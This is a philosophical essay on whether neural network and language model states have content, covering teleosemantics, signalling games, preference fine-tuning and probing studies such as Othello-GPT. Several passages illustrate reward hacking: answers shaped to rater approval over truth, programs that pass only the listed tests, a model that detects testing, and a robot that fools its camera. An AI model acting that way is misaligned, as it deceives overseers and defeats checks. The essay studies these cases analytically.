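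On this view, the bird's state represents monarchs, or perhaps foul-tasting butterflies, and it misrepresents the five viceroys. Avoiding butterflies with those wings benefits the bird because monarchs taste foul, and the wings matter only because they correlate with the taste. Shea escapes the dilemma by denying that the degree of correlation settles content. The same approach works fairly well for Fido. Hiding helps him because Clyde is drunk and violent, not because the lock is making a noise.

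For the rat, however, it seems to give a different answer from Dretske's. Pressing the bar produces food because the second switch has connected the bar to the dispenser, while the light is useful only because it comes on at the same time. So C would represent the bar as connected and not the light as being on. (The content "pressing will produce food" comes close to restating the success instead of explaining it. Shea rejects "something that will promote fitness" as a content for the frog's state for that reason.)

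The classifier is a harder case. The label "waterbird" scores well when the picture contains a waterbird, so a state that responded only to water would seem to represent waterbirds, though badly. Shea accepts a similar result for the kimus, creatures imagined by the philosopher Paul Pietroski. Kimus like the red of the sun and climb hills at dusk to see it, which keeps them away from the snorfs that hunt in the valleys. Shea says that kimus, if they are simple enough, represent the snorf-free direction even though they can't detect snorfs.

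An engineer who found the classifier's state would probably call it a water detector, and Shea's theory can partly allow for this when a network has several relevant components. He holds that different steps in a computation will usually have different contents, because otherwise we couldn't explain how the steps work together. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, shows some evidence of this kind of division. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) lists the phrases that best fit individual attention heads when the model processes Waterbirds pictures. One head's phrases include a garden pond and a beach cove, while another's include a seagull, dogs and a marsupial.

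In a classifier organized like this, one state could represent water and a later state could represent a waterbird. When a landbird appeared over the sea, the first would be correct and the second would be wrong. This seems better than saying that a single state has both contents, but it depends on the network having separate states. It also depends on what training counted as success, since a network trained on people's approval might succeed by giving false answers that people approve of.

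### Natural properties and tolerable indeterminacy

Shea also argues that arbitrary disjunctions such as "monarch or viceroy" are poor candidates for content because they rarely appear in causal explanations. Artiga adds that explaining why some properties are more natural than others is a general problem in philosophy, which a theory of content shouldn't be expected to solve by itself. Martínez proposes that the content of a simple state is a cluster of properties that occur together for a causal reason, such as the color, shape and food value of a peach. On that proposal, the bird's state would presumably represent monarchs.

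This is a good reason to reject contrived contents such as arbitrary disjunctions, but many of the competing contents, such as "having orange and black wings", aren't contrived. Water is at least as natural a category as waterbirds, which are a loose grouping of many species, so an appeal to naturalness could even favor the background over the bird.

After applying all his requirements, Shea still can't choose between "fly" and "flying nutritious object" for the frog, and says loosely that the frog's state represents something "flyish". He thinks this is acceptable because a simple system with few interacting parts should have less definite contents than a human mind. In *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, Bergman (2021) defends accepting indeterminacy more generally by comparing it to vagueness. A word like "bald" has no sharp boundary, but it still means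 something. Bergman also points out that theorists disagree about which content a successful theory should give the frog's state, and argues that the best explanation is that no single answer is right. On this view, human beliefs can still have definite contents because of their role in inference.

Artiga replies that we normally attribute one content to a state, both in science and in everyday life, and that accepting indeterminacy here would probably mean accepting it for many states in the human brain. Artiga also thinks it doesn't help to say that a state represents all the candidates at once. It's implausible that a dragonfly that catches mosquitoes represents something as black, small, nutritious, non-poisonous and good for its fitness.

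Disagreement among theorists is weak evidence for Bergman's view, since philosophers also disagree about questions that have answers. Indeterminacy seems more tolerable when the choice between candidate contents rarely affects whether the state counts as wrong. The choice between "fly" and "flying nutritious object" will rarely affect this in the frog's usual surroundings. The choice between "waterbird" and "water" affects it for every picture in which the background doesn't suit the bird, and those are the pictures on which we most want to know whether the state is wrong.

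### What interventions on activations can add

Interventions can separate conditions that always went together in training. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) explains that ordinary inputs show how a model's output depends on its activations only within the range of variation those inputs contain. If water and waterbirds always occur together, observing a feature on such pictures won't show which of them it responds to, but swapping the backgrounds will. Ablating the feature then tests whether it affects the label. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) combines correlation with intervention by selecting features that are more active when the confounding property is present, setting them to zero, and measuring accuracy on the worst-performing group.

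A failed ablation is weaker evidence. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that blurring the image regions that certain features picked out reduced a classifier's evidence for its answer more than blurring random regions did. But suppressing the features had a much smaller effect and never changed the classifier's answer. The same visual evidence probably also reached the output through other features.

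Successful ablations can also have effects that are hard to interpret. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) studied Waterbirds classifiers that first score a list of named concepts and then choose a label from the scores. Removing the background concepts from one classifier without retraining it raised accuracy on landbirds over water by 40 percentage points, but lowered it on waterbirds over water by 53 points. Accuracy on waterbirds over land also fell, by 23 points, but it should have risen, because a land background should have counted against the label "waterbird". The removal seems to have biased the model toward "landbird" in general. When the researchers retrained the model with only the bird concepts, its accuracy on the two hardest groups rose by 6 and 10 points.

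Shea suggests a more direct test of content, which is to ask which of a state's correlations would affect performance most if it became stronger or weaker. Suppose a unit follows water perfectly and alone determines the label. With 95% of the birds on their usual backgrounds, the classifier is right 95% of the time. If the backgrounds become unrelated to the birds, accuracy falls to 50%, although the unit still follows water perfectly. If the unit instead follows another cue that correlates equally well with waterbirds, accuracy stays at 95%, although the unit no longer follows water. Performance therefore depends on the unit's correlation with waterbirds.

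Karen Neander could accept all these results and still say that the unit represents water, because she ties the content of simple states to what a system is causally sensitive to and can discriminate. She and Shea would agree about what activates the unit, what it causes, and why training gave it that effect, but disagree about whether it is in error when it responds to a landbird over the sea. Geiger and colleagues warn that loose rules for matching a network's activations to a computation allow too many claims about what the network represents. Stricter rules would exclude some of those claims, but Shea's test supports waterbirds as the content only if success determines content, and no intervention on the unit can establish that it does.

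## What reward and feedback select for

If success determines content, then what a network represents depends on what counts as success in training. A bird classifier succeeds when its label matches the one in the training data. A language model trained on people's ratings succeeds when the raters like its answer, and raters are sometimes wrong. In several theories close to Dretske's, feedback can determine what a state represents even if the state indicated nothing before learning began.

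### Signals that start without a meaning

The simplest of these theories comes from signalling games, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced and Brian Skyrms later combined with evolution and learning. A sender sees which of several conditions holds but can't act on it, while a receiver can act but sees only the sender's signal. The Philosophers' Magazine illustrates the game with Robert Newman, the sexton of the Old North Church. The British are equally likely to come by land or by sea. Newman can see which, but he has no signal that means anything to the colonists he wants to warn.

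In *Learning to signal*, Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues analyze a learning rule for this kind of game that needs only urns and balls. Newman would have one urn for land and one for sea, each starting with a ball marked A and a ball marked B. The colonists would have one urn for each signal, each starting with a ball marked "land" and a ball marked "sea". Newman draws a ball from the urn for the invasion he sees and sends the signal marked on it. The colonists draw a ball from the urn for that signal and prepare for the invasion marked on it. Each side then returns its ball to its urn, and adds another ball of the same kind only if the colonists prepared correctly.

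Let F be an invasion by sea, C the signal A, and M preparing for an invasion by sea. At first, C carries no information about F, and the colonists are right half the time. Then the British come by sea, and by chance Newman draws A and the colonists draw "sea". Newman's sea urn now holds two A balls and one B, and the colonists' A urn holds two "sea" balls and one "land". The next time the British come by sea, Newman will send A with probability 2/3, and colonists who see A will prepare for the sea with probability 2/3. The overall chance of success has risen only from 0.5 to about 0.51. But Argiento and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the proportion of successes approaches 100% as the game continues. The two possible codes, A for sea and A for land, are equally likely to emerge.

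Skyrms measures what a signal tells us about a condition by comparing the condition's probability with and without the signal. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, give the measure as

log₂(P(F|C) / P(F)).

At the start this is log₂(0.5/0.5), or 0 bits. After the one success, C raises the probability of an invasion by sea to 4/7, which gives about 0.19 bits. Once the code is perfect, P(F|C) is 1 and the signal carries log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit.

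C doesn't indicate anything before learning, unlike the state in Dretske's rat. The link from F to C and the link from C to M develop together, as they did in the small network that built its own detector. The priority problem doesn't arise, because the theory doesn't need an earlier correlation to explain why C causes M. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms 2008) describes the meaning of such signals as purely conventional.

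Learning doesn't always produce a good code. Skyrms shows that when one condition is much more likely than the other, a population can settle into ignoring the signal and always doing what suits the more likely condition. With three conditions, it can settle into using the same signal for two of them. Something similar could happen to a language model whose users mostly say true things. If 95% of their statements are true, a model that agrees with all of them will be right 95% of the time. In the one-weight network, even a perfect detector of falsehood would have a covariance of only 0.0475 with the target, compared with 0.25 if half the statements were false.

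The amount of information a signal carries also doesn't depend on whether the signal is used well. If the colonists always prepared for the wrong invasion, A would still carry 1 bit. Shea and colleagues therefore define a second kind of content, functional content, which a signal has only if some form of selection keeps its use stable. This content is the condition or conditions in which acting on the signal leaves both sender and receiver better off than they would be without signals. Vervet monkeys run for the trees when they hear a certain alarm call. If this has been useful because of snakes, the call means "snake", even if most calls are false alarms.

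In one of their examples, males advertise their quality to females. In effect, a quarter of the males are high quality. These males always send a costly signal, and low-quality males send it a third of the time, so half of all such signals come from low-quality males. By Skyrms's measure, the signal carries 1 bit in favor of high quality, because it raises the probability from 0.25 to 0.5. But it doesn't rule out low quality, so by this measure it has no definite content that could be false. Males and females both do better than they would without signals only if the male is high quality. The functional content is therefore "high-quality male", and the half of the signals that low-quality males send are false.

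### Outcomes that feedback stabilizes

Shea applies a similar idea to states inside a single system. In his theory, the success that determines a state's content is achieving what he calls a task function. This is an outcome that some process has stabilized and that the system produces robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in varied conditions. Natural selection or learning from feedback can stabilize an outcome, as can the outcome's contribution to keeping an organism alive. An engineer's intentions can also give a machine a task function, but Shea sets these cases aside because the function is then borrowed from the engineer.

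He illustrates the theory with a simple robot that moves along a line until it reaches a power source. One internal quantity, r, correlates with the robot's position. Another, t, changes at random until the robot happens to recharge, and then stays fixed. The robot calculates δ = t − r, uses the result to set its speed, and stops when δ is 0. If the power source is at position 7 and noise makes r too high by 1, the robot stops at 6. It fails to recharge because r misrepresents its position. Before its first recharge, stopping at 6 would not have counted as a failure, because feedback had not yet stabilized any outcome. (Shea also allows content to come from a correspondence between relations. His example is the cognitive map in a rat's hippocampus, where relations among brain states correspond to relations among places.)

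A learned function doesn't have to serve any wider purpose. Shea describes a child who learns to clap because a parent smiles, and the clapping then has the function of making the parent smile. A rat that learns to press a lever to stimulate the reward centers of its brain acquires a new task function, although pressing the lever does nothing for its survival. The same should be true of a network, so if its developers want accurate answers but the feedback depends on something else, training stabilizes that other outcome.

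Some states in a system trained by reward may represent reward itself. Rusanen and colleagues (2021), in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, analyze systems that choose actions by maximizing expected future reward in light of a predictive model of the world. They argue that reinforcement learning offers a way to express action-oriented views of cognition in terms of representations. The simplest estimate of reward, V, changes after each reward R by

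V → V + α(R − V),

where α sets the size of the step, so V moves toward the average reward. On Shea's theory, V would represent the expected reward if its correlation with reward explained how the system chose well. When people's ratings provide the reward, a state of this kind inside a language model would represent expected approval.

### Selecting states for accuracy

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), by the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, argues that a language model's states can be about things outside language, regardless of what meaning people project onto those states. For this, a state must have suitable causal and informational relations to something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

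They think the information condition is fairly easy to meet. People wrote the training text in response to the world, so the text carries information about the world, and so do states that respond to the text. This route is indirect, but most people can think about enriched uranium without ever having encountered it, because of what others have said or written.

The condition about selection is harder to meet, because a model learns by predicting words, and a prediction is right or wrong only in relation to a text. Commenting on their paper in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière say their most straightforward argument appeals to fine-tuning. When fine-tuning selects for accurate answers, success depends on how the world is. On this view, states that help a model produce true answers persist because they carry information that matters to success. Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively,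 that prediction alone may sometimes be enough to meet the condition.

A 2025 version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* gives a simplified example in which judges compare pairs of answers and rank them only by how truthful they are. Direct preference optimization then makes the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Through this training, the model's states come to have the function of tracking the relevant facts. The model may still sometimes invent facts, because a state can have a function without always performing it.

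Grindrod objected in 2024 that fine-tuning is too marginal to determine whether a model has content, since pretraining already produces most of its abilities. *The Vector Grounding Problem* replies that whether a system's states have content doesn't depend on how impressive its outputs are, since many simple animals have states with content and a complex system could lack them. This seems right. Shea's robot, for example, has states with content although it can only move along a line to a power source.

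It is harder to establish that fine-tuning selected a state for being accurate. The loss in direct preference optimization is

L = −log σ(β[log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋))]).

Here y₊ is the preferred answer, y₋ is the rejected one, π is the probability the model now gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage. The number β sets how strongly the preference counts, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). Truth affects the loss only by affecting which answer the judges prefer. Training on the same choices changes the model in the same way whether the judges checked the facts or guessed.

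A state can also persist through fine-tuning without having been selected, because gradient descent leaves a weight unchanged if changing it wouldn't affect the loss. Du and colleagues found that base and fine-tuned models distinguish true from false statements in nearly the same way. This finding is therefore compatible with Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument but only weakly supports it. A better test would be to fine-tune two copies of a model, one with ratings that depend on truth and one with ratings that don't, and check whether the state keeps its influence only in the first.

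### True answers and approved answers

In their simplified example, the judges rank answers by truth alone. Real raters can only go by what they believe or manage to check. For example, given 100 possible answers, half of them true, raters might make ten mistakes.

| Kind of answer | Example | Number | True | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar truth | Canberra is the capital of Australia | 45 | Yes | Yes |
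| Surprising truth | A day on Venus is longer than its year | 5 | Yes | No |
| Popular error | The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon | 5 | No | Yes |
| Obvious error | Sydney is the capital of Australia | 45 | No | No |

Suppose M is the act of giving the answer. An approved answer earns 1 point, a rejected answer loses 1 point, and silence earns nothing. Suppose also that training has linked M to a "truth state" in one network and to an "approval state" in another. The truth state is active for exactly the 50 true answers, and the approval state is active for exactly the 50 approved ones. The theories disagree about what these states represent.

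Under Skyrms's measure, each state carries 1 bit of information about the condition it follows and log₂(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.85 bits about the other. Neither state is ever in error, because the measure doesn't determine which of the two conditions the state represents.

On the strict reading of Dretske, each state represents what it correlates with perfectly, so the truth state represents truth and the approval state represents approval. The truth state is therefore right about Venus, even though the network loses a point for the answer.

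Functional content gives a different result, assuming that each state is a signal from one part of the network to another and that the network can't detect the raters' mistakes without the approval state. Acting on the truth state leads to reward only when an answer is both true and approved, so its functional content is "true and approved", and it is wrong about Venus. Acting on the approval state leads to reward for every approved answer, true or false, so its content is approval, and it makes no error about the Great Wall.

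On Shea's theory, an internal state's content also seems to depend on what the raters believe rather than on the facts. Training stabilizes approval, and a state's correlation with truth helps to explain approval only because truth correlates with what raters accept. The content could be "will be approved", but that comes close to restating the success, so a better candidate is something like "fits what the raters believe". On that reading, even a state that tracked truth perfectly would misrepresent the answer about Venus.

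Coelho Mollo and Millière would presumably say that both states represent truth if the ratings selected for accuracy. The approval state would then be wrong about the Great Wall, which is what we would want to say about a model that repeats a popular error. But their argument works only if the ratings depend on the facts, which they do more for some subjects than for others. Raters believe that Canberra is the capital because it is, and their ratings would soon change if the capital moved, but their belief about the Great Wall doesn't depend on what is visible from the Moon. The 2025 version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* limits the claim to fine-tuning that makes accuracy an explicit criterion, and to subjects where that fine-tuning emphasized accuracy. But instructing raters to reward accuracy isn't enough if they can't tell which answers are accurate.

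Which state gains control also depends on what the network can already detect. Suppose the small network's target is 1 for approved answers and 0 for the rest, and its bias keeps adjusting. If only the truth state is available, its weight settles at 0.8, so a network can learn to rely on truth even though training only rewards approval. If both states are available, both weights rise at first, by 0.2η for the truth state and 0.25η for the approval state. With η at 0.1, the truth state's weight reaches about 0.34 after about 55 steps, then slowly shrinks toward 0 while the approval state's weight approaches 1. After 200 steps, the truth state's weight is still about 0.18. A short period of fine-tuning might therefore leave a truth state with some influence that longer training on the same ratings would remove.

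Pandey's 2026 experiments nearly separate the two kinds of state in real models. Silencing the attention heads that respond to wrong statements made Gemma-2-2B more deferential without making it less accurate at judging facts, and Meta's revised training made a Llama model less deferential without removing such heads.

This fits the view that the heads respond to something close to falsity and that later training determines what they do. It would be harder to explain if they responded to the raters' approval, because changing what training rewards should then have changed what they respond to. However, a user's opinion is not the same as a rater's, and none of these experiments varied the facts and the ratings independently. A more direct test would fine-tune copies of one model on questions where researchers know the raters are mistaken, rewarding the true answer in some copies and the approved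 answer in others. If the same state came to control the answers in both, then either its content depends on more than what it responds to, or the reward makes no difference to its content.

The selected state may also represent something for which we have no familiar word. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a network's contents could be partly or wholly "alien", because its training and its conditions for success differ so much from ours. A state might track a mixture of confident wording, common opinion and agreement with earlier sentences, because that mixture happened to predict the ratings. Neither "true" nor "approved" would then correctly describe what the state represents.

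### Proofs, programs and robots

Automatic checks remove some of the raters' mistakes. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so acceptance and validity almost always coincide. The remaining errors are mostly cases where the formal statement doesn't match what people meant. Shea's theory would probably make validity the content, because validity explains why the checker accepts the proof, while "the checker will accept this" only restates the success. But validity is a fact about symbols, so reward for proofs could select states that track whether a step follows, but it wouldn't help give a model states about Canberra.

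Tests of computer programs are looser. If a task asks for a program that recognizes prime numbers, and the tests use only 2, 3, 4, 9 and 11, then a program that lists those five answers will pass. Reward would favor a state that tracked which inputs were in the tests as much as one that tracked whether a number was prime. More tests help against ordinary mistakes. A program that is wrong about a random 10% of inputs has a 59% chance of passing five random tests, but only about a 0.5% chance of passing fifty. More tests help less against a model that can detect when someone is testing its program, because the program can then pass any number of tests and still be wrong on other inputs.

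A robot body does not by itself give a language model a more direct connection to the world. The 2025 version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* discusses SayCan, in which a language model breaks a spoken instruction into steps that a robot carries out. Nobody trained the language model further on whether the robot succeeded, so on this theory the robot's movements add nothing to the content of the model's states. RT-2's developers, by contrast, took a model that already handled images and text and fine-tuned it to control a robot.

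Coelho Mollo and Millière say that more recent models, including Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, couple perception, action and success during training. They argue that at least some of these models' states persist because they help the robot choose actions that change the world in a certain way. The strength of this argument depends on the kind of training. If a model learns to copy recorded movements, the loss depends only on how closely its movements match the recordings, so whether they would have worked has no effect. The world matters only because the people who made the recordings usually succeeded, so the model is in a similar position to a language model learning from text.

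Rewarding a physical result can avoid this problem. If a robot earns a point only when a cup ends up on a shelf, then a state that tracks the cup's position can gain control of the robot's behavior because of where the cup actually is. But something still has to detect that the cup is on the shelf. If a camera does it, the robot could learn to hold the cup where it only appears to be on the shelf in the camera's image. The camera then plays the same role as the raters who approved the answer about the Great Wall.

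## Whether learning to predict text gives states content about the world

Human raters and cameras can be wrong, but they do respond to what a model has produced. Pretraining involves no such check, because the training program only compares the model's predictions with a document that someone has already written. Averaged over all the places where a given context occurs in the training text, the loss is

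L = −Σ p*(x) log q(x),

where p*(x) is the share of cases in which token x comes next and q(x) is the probability the model gives it. The loss is lowest when q equals p*, so the model does best by giving each continuation the probability with which people actually write it.

Suppose that after the words "The capital of Australia is", 80% of writers put "Canberra" and 20% put "Sydney". A model that gives these words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has an average loss of 0.50. A model that gives "Canberra" 0.99 and "Sydney" 0.01 is closer to the truth, but its average loss is higher, at 0.93. The fact that Canberra is the capital can help link a state of the model to the word "Canberra", but only by affecting what people write. Philosophers disagree about whether this indirect link is enough to give the state content about the world.

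### The positions

In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) sorts the answers into five positions. They concern inferential meaning, which lies in relations between expressions, and referential meaning, which relates expressions to things.

- John Searle, and later Bender and Koller, hold that a system trained only on text learns syntax and no meaning.
- Piantadosi and Hill allow inferential meaning. The model learns that a car is a vehicle, but "car" doesn't refer to anything for it.
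- Pavlick and others add referential meaning, on the ground that relations among the model's internal states mirror relations in the world.
- Cappelen and Dever, among others, also accept referential meaning, but base it on the model's place in a chain of speakers.
- Butlin, writing in 2021, and Coelho Mollo and Millière base referential meaning on human feedback, so that chatbots can have it and purely pretrained models cannot.

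Søgaard prefers a sixth position, which combines internal structure with the chain of speakers. For example, structure may determine what color words refer to, while a proper name refers through the chain.

A theorist can treat a model's words and its internal states differently. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that a model's words have meaning because it uses a language that people already share. Grindrod denies that pretraining gives the model's internal states the kind of content that mental states have. That would require a function involving the world, and predicting missing words concerns only relations between words. A model trained on a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions referred to nothing would presumably still learn to predict that language well.

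That seems right, but it doesn't establish Grindrod's conclusion about ordinary text. The learning rule that taught Dretske's rat to respond to a light would also have taught it to respond to a sound. The rat's state concerns the light because food in that box depended on the light. Similarly, many patterns in ordinary text exist because of how the world is, even though the patterns in the artificial language would have nothing to do with the world.

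Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that lowering the loss is enough to count as selection, because weights that reduce prediction error tend to persist, as traits that increase fitness do. They think it doesn't matter that genetic mutations are random while gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. For Dretske, the difference may even be an advantage, because he wanted functions to come from an individual's learning.

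The comparison with evolution shows only that a network's states have the function of lowering the loss, not which correlation lets them do so. Søgaard imagines two models that both learn to complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because of the word "slams" and the other because of the name "Benny". Their loss on that sentence could be exactly the same. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore need the further claim that representing the world can be an efficient way to predict words. Their example is a physics textbook, whose next word would be easier to predict for a model with some grasp of physics.

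Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar argument, but more tentatively and for fewer cases. They distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from ultimate functions that it fulfills by doing so. In a board game, the most efficient way to reduce prediction error may be to learn the rules, and the model would then have the ultimate function of predicting legal moves. Søgaard's map, which credits them with the view that only chatbots have referential meaning, omits this exception.

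Søgaard objects to giving chatbots a special status. Suppose a pretrained model already performs so well that fine-tuning changes none of its weights. The models before and after fine-tuning would be identical, but only the fine-tuned one could refer to anything, and every copy would inherit its status from the file it came from. Søgaard finds this absurd. A defender of fine-tuning could reply that training which changes nothing hasn't selected anything, so neither model refers. In any case, every theory that bases content on history allows identical systems to differ in content, as the Swampman story illustrates. The objection therefore counts as much against Dretske as against Coelho Mollo and Millière.

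### Othello

The best-known evidence that prediction can produce more than a record of word patterns comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the same color, and the trapped discs then change color. One move can therefore change squares far from the new disc.

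In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves such as "F5, D6, C3". The model started with random weights and received no rules and no picture of the board. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that players can fill. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The researchers then trained another model without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible openings. Its error rate was still 0.02%, so memorized games can't explain the success.

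Li and colleagues tested whether the model tracked the board by training probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations. The best probe got the state of a square (black, white or empty) wrong only 1.7% of the time. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on a network with random weights. This establishes a correlation between the trained model's activations and the board state, but a probe might pick up information that the model never uses.

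They therefore changed the model's activations. In a typical test, they chose a white disc, adjusted the activations until the probe reported a black disc instead, and let the model continue its computation. If the model uses this state, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the altered board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, report the results for 1,000 positions. Without the change, the model's predictions averaged 2.72 errors when compared with the legal moves on the altered board. The change reduced this average to 0.12. The method worked even for boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce.

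Nanda and colleagues also found a simpler description of the state. Li and colleagues had needed a nonlinear probe, because linear probes for black and white got at least a fifth of squares wrong. Nanda and colleagues instead classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and a linear probe was then correct up to 99.6% of the time. To change the model's predictions, they only had to add a vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to its activations. This reduced the average number of errors to 0.10 for flipped discs and 0.02 for erased ones.

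Whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move, not on which discs are black. The state that is easiest to read off the activations is the one that most directly helps to predict legal moves, as one would expect if training selected it for that reason.

From about the middle of the game, the model often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one in which a probe could read the whole board correctly. Selection by loss may explain this too. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler circuits may be enough late in the game, when most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves. Suppose that 40 squares are empty and 10 of them are legal, with each legal move equally likely. A model that tracked only which squares were empty could reach a loss of ln 40, or 3.69, while one that tracked the whole board could reach ln 10, or 2.30. With 5 empty squares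 and 4 legal moves, the two figures are 1.61 and 1.39, so tracking the board lowers the loss much less. Changing the board state late in the game still altered the predictions almost as reliably as before, though, so the board state still matters in these positions.

Later work partly supports and partly complicates the result. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. They report recovering the board with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples, and that the models had learned similar board features. In the 2026 version of their paper, Goldstein and Levinstein cite research by Lin and colleagues suggesting that Othello-GPT computes moves from board positions using thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general ones. These rules still take the board state as input,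 so the finding concerns how the model uses its board state more than whether it has one.

There is less direct evidence about selection. The comparison with an untrained network shows that training produced the board state, but not that it did so because the state tracks the board. Li and colleagues also trained a model on championship games, which played illegal moves more often, 5.17% of the time. The best probe of its board state was wrong 9.4% of the time. Better board states thus accompanied better predictions, but this model had only about 112,000 games to learn from. A stricter test would train one model on sequences that depend on the board and another on the same number of sequences that do not.

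*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* calls the board an external state.

This 2025 paper stresses that the model learned from transcripts alone and never saw a board. Yet the moves so far determine the position, so "the square holds one of my discs" is also a complicated property of the text. The 20 million random games may never have had a physical board. Goldstein and Levinstein concede in their 2024 version that the rules of Othello are like a grammar that permits some moves and forbids others. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a game has a small world of its own, with pieces and positions that aren't parts of language. The success with impossible boards gives them some support, because no legal list of moves corresponds to the state the researchers imposed. But we can't use Othello to learn what happens when the text and the world disagree, because the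 transcript of a game always matches its position.

### Places and dates

Text about geography can be wrong, so it makes a better test. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, studied Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters that had been through pretraining only. They gave the models the names of places and events and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. They then fitted a linear probe,

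Ŵ = argmin ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²,

where each row of A holds the activations for one name, Y holds the true coordinates or dates, and W holds the probe's weights. The term with λ discourages large weights, which helps to keep the probe from fitting noise.

The probe's predictions for names left out of the fitting closely matched the real locations and dates. Gurnee and Tegmark also found individual neurons that tracked position or time. Only the probe learned from coordinates, so the models must have picked up the relevant information from text.

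*More than Correlation* (2023) tested whether models use such information. The researchers fitted probes for latitude and longitude to two other models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They then pushed a city's activations toward or away from the values the probe associated with the city's true location, and asked the model which country the city was in. Pushing the activations away made the answers much worse, while pushing them toward the true location helped only slightly, perhaps because the models were already performing about as well as they could.

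Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, doubts that a structural correspondence with the world is enough to give a model's internal states content about it. Williams assumes for the sake of argument that a set of internal states can represent a set of things by having the same pattern of relations, as a map does. But such correspondences are easy to find. For example, distances between states in a frog's brain might by chance match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. On Williams's account, a correspondence gives a state content only if the system exploits it. This means that the system's processing depends on the relations between its internal states, and that it succeeds at its task because those relations match the ones outside.

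There is some evidence that processing depends on such relations. Williams describes a study by Merullo and colleagues in which adding one vector to a model's activations changed its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The same vector changed "China" to "Beijing", though adding it had no effect in 37% of cases.

It is harder to show that a match with the world explains success, because a model's training determines what counts as success. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and few people had heard yet. "Warsaw" would be a false answer to a question about the capital, but it would still be the most probable next word. Williams argues that it would therefore still be a success for a purely pretrained model. *More than Correlation* scored two such models by whether their answers were true, when it should have used how probable the answers were. It also didn't compare the match with geography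 to a match with patterns of word use.

That comparison matters because the statistics of text themselves reflect distances in space and time. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) traces models' maps of space and time to the fact that how often two place names or dates occur together depends mainly on how far apart the places or times are. The paper proves that in simple word-embedding models this pattern produces circles for the months of the year and curved sheets for maps, and finds that the predictions also hold for larger language models.

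The map inside a model could represent patterns of word use and resemble the Earth only because those patterns do. Williams proposes testing this by adjusting the activations to match real geography more closely in one test and patterns of word use more closely in another, then checking which change improves the model's predictions. This works only if geography and word use differ somewhere. For instance, London and New York may appear together in text more often than their distance would suggest. If adjusting the activations to reflect their true distance improved prediction, that would be evidence that the map represents the Earth.

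### Selected for the world or for the text

The argument from means to ends is that tracking a feature of the world, F, is the best way to predict text about F, so pretraining selects states for tracking F. A state can have the function of tracking F as well as the function of predicting text, just as a heart has the function of pumping blood and, by doing so, of keeping the animal alive. This answers the objection that pretraining selects states only for predicting text. The harder problem is whether tracking F is the best way to predict text about it.

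Suppose a model has to predict whether a writer will say that F holds. Five earlier writers have each reported on F, and each has a 90% chance of being right. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 99% of the time. F also explains why the writers tend to agree. Given whether F holds, the earlier reports don't help predict what the next writer will say, so a state that combined them into an estimate of F would be the best guide to the next report.

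Now suppose all six writers copied the same reference book, which is right 90% of the time. A state that tracked the book's answer would predict the next report perfectly, while a state that tracked F would be wrong one time in ten. The argument therefore works for facts that many people report independently, such as whether it rained in London on a certain day, but not for shared mistakes, such as the belief that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, because tracking the belief predicts the text better than tracking the fact.

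Limited memory can also favor tracking the world. Søgaard points out that language models are too small to memorize most of their training text, so they must find a way to guess. A list of the distances between every pair of 1,000 cities would contain 499,500 numbers, while the cities' latitudes and longitudes take only 2,000. Likewise, a model may need only one record of the world's capitals to predict both well-informed and badly informed writers. Williams considers a model that starts from the true capital and then adjusts its answer because the text seems to come from someone who knows little geography. The output would succeed as a prediction because it was false, but the first step would still depend on the facts.

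The Kraków example makes even this less certain. If C represents Warsaw as the capital, C becomes false on the day the capital moves, but the model's predictions don't get worse until people write about the change. Until then, the error in C explains no failure, whereas on theories such as Shea's, misrepresentation is supposed to explain why a system fails. If C instead represents what people generally say, it becomes false only when the text changes, which is also when the model starts to fail.

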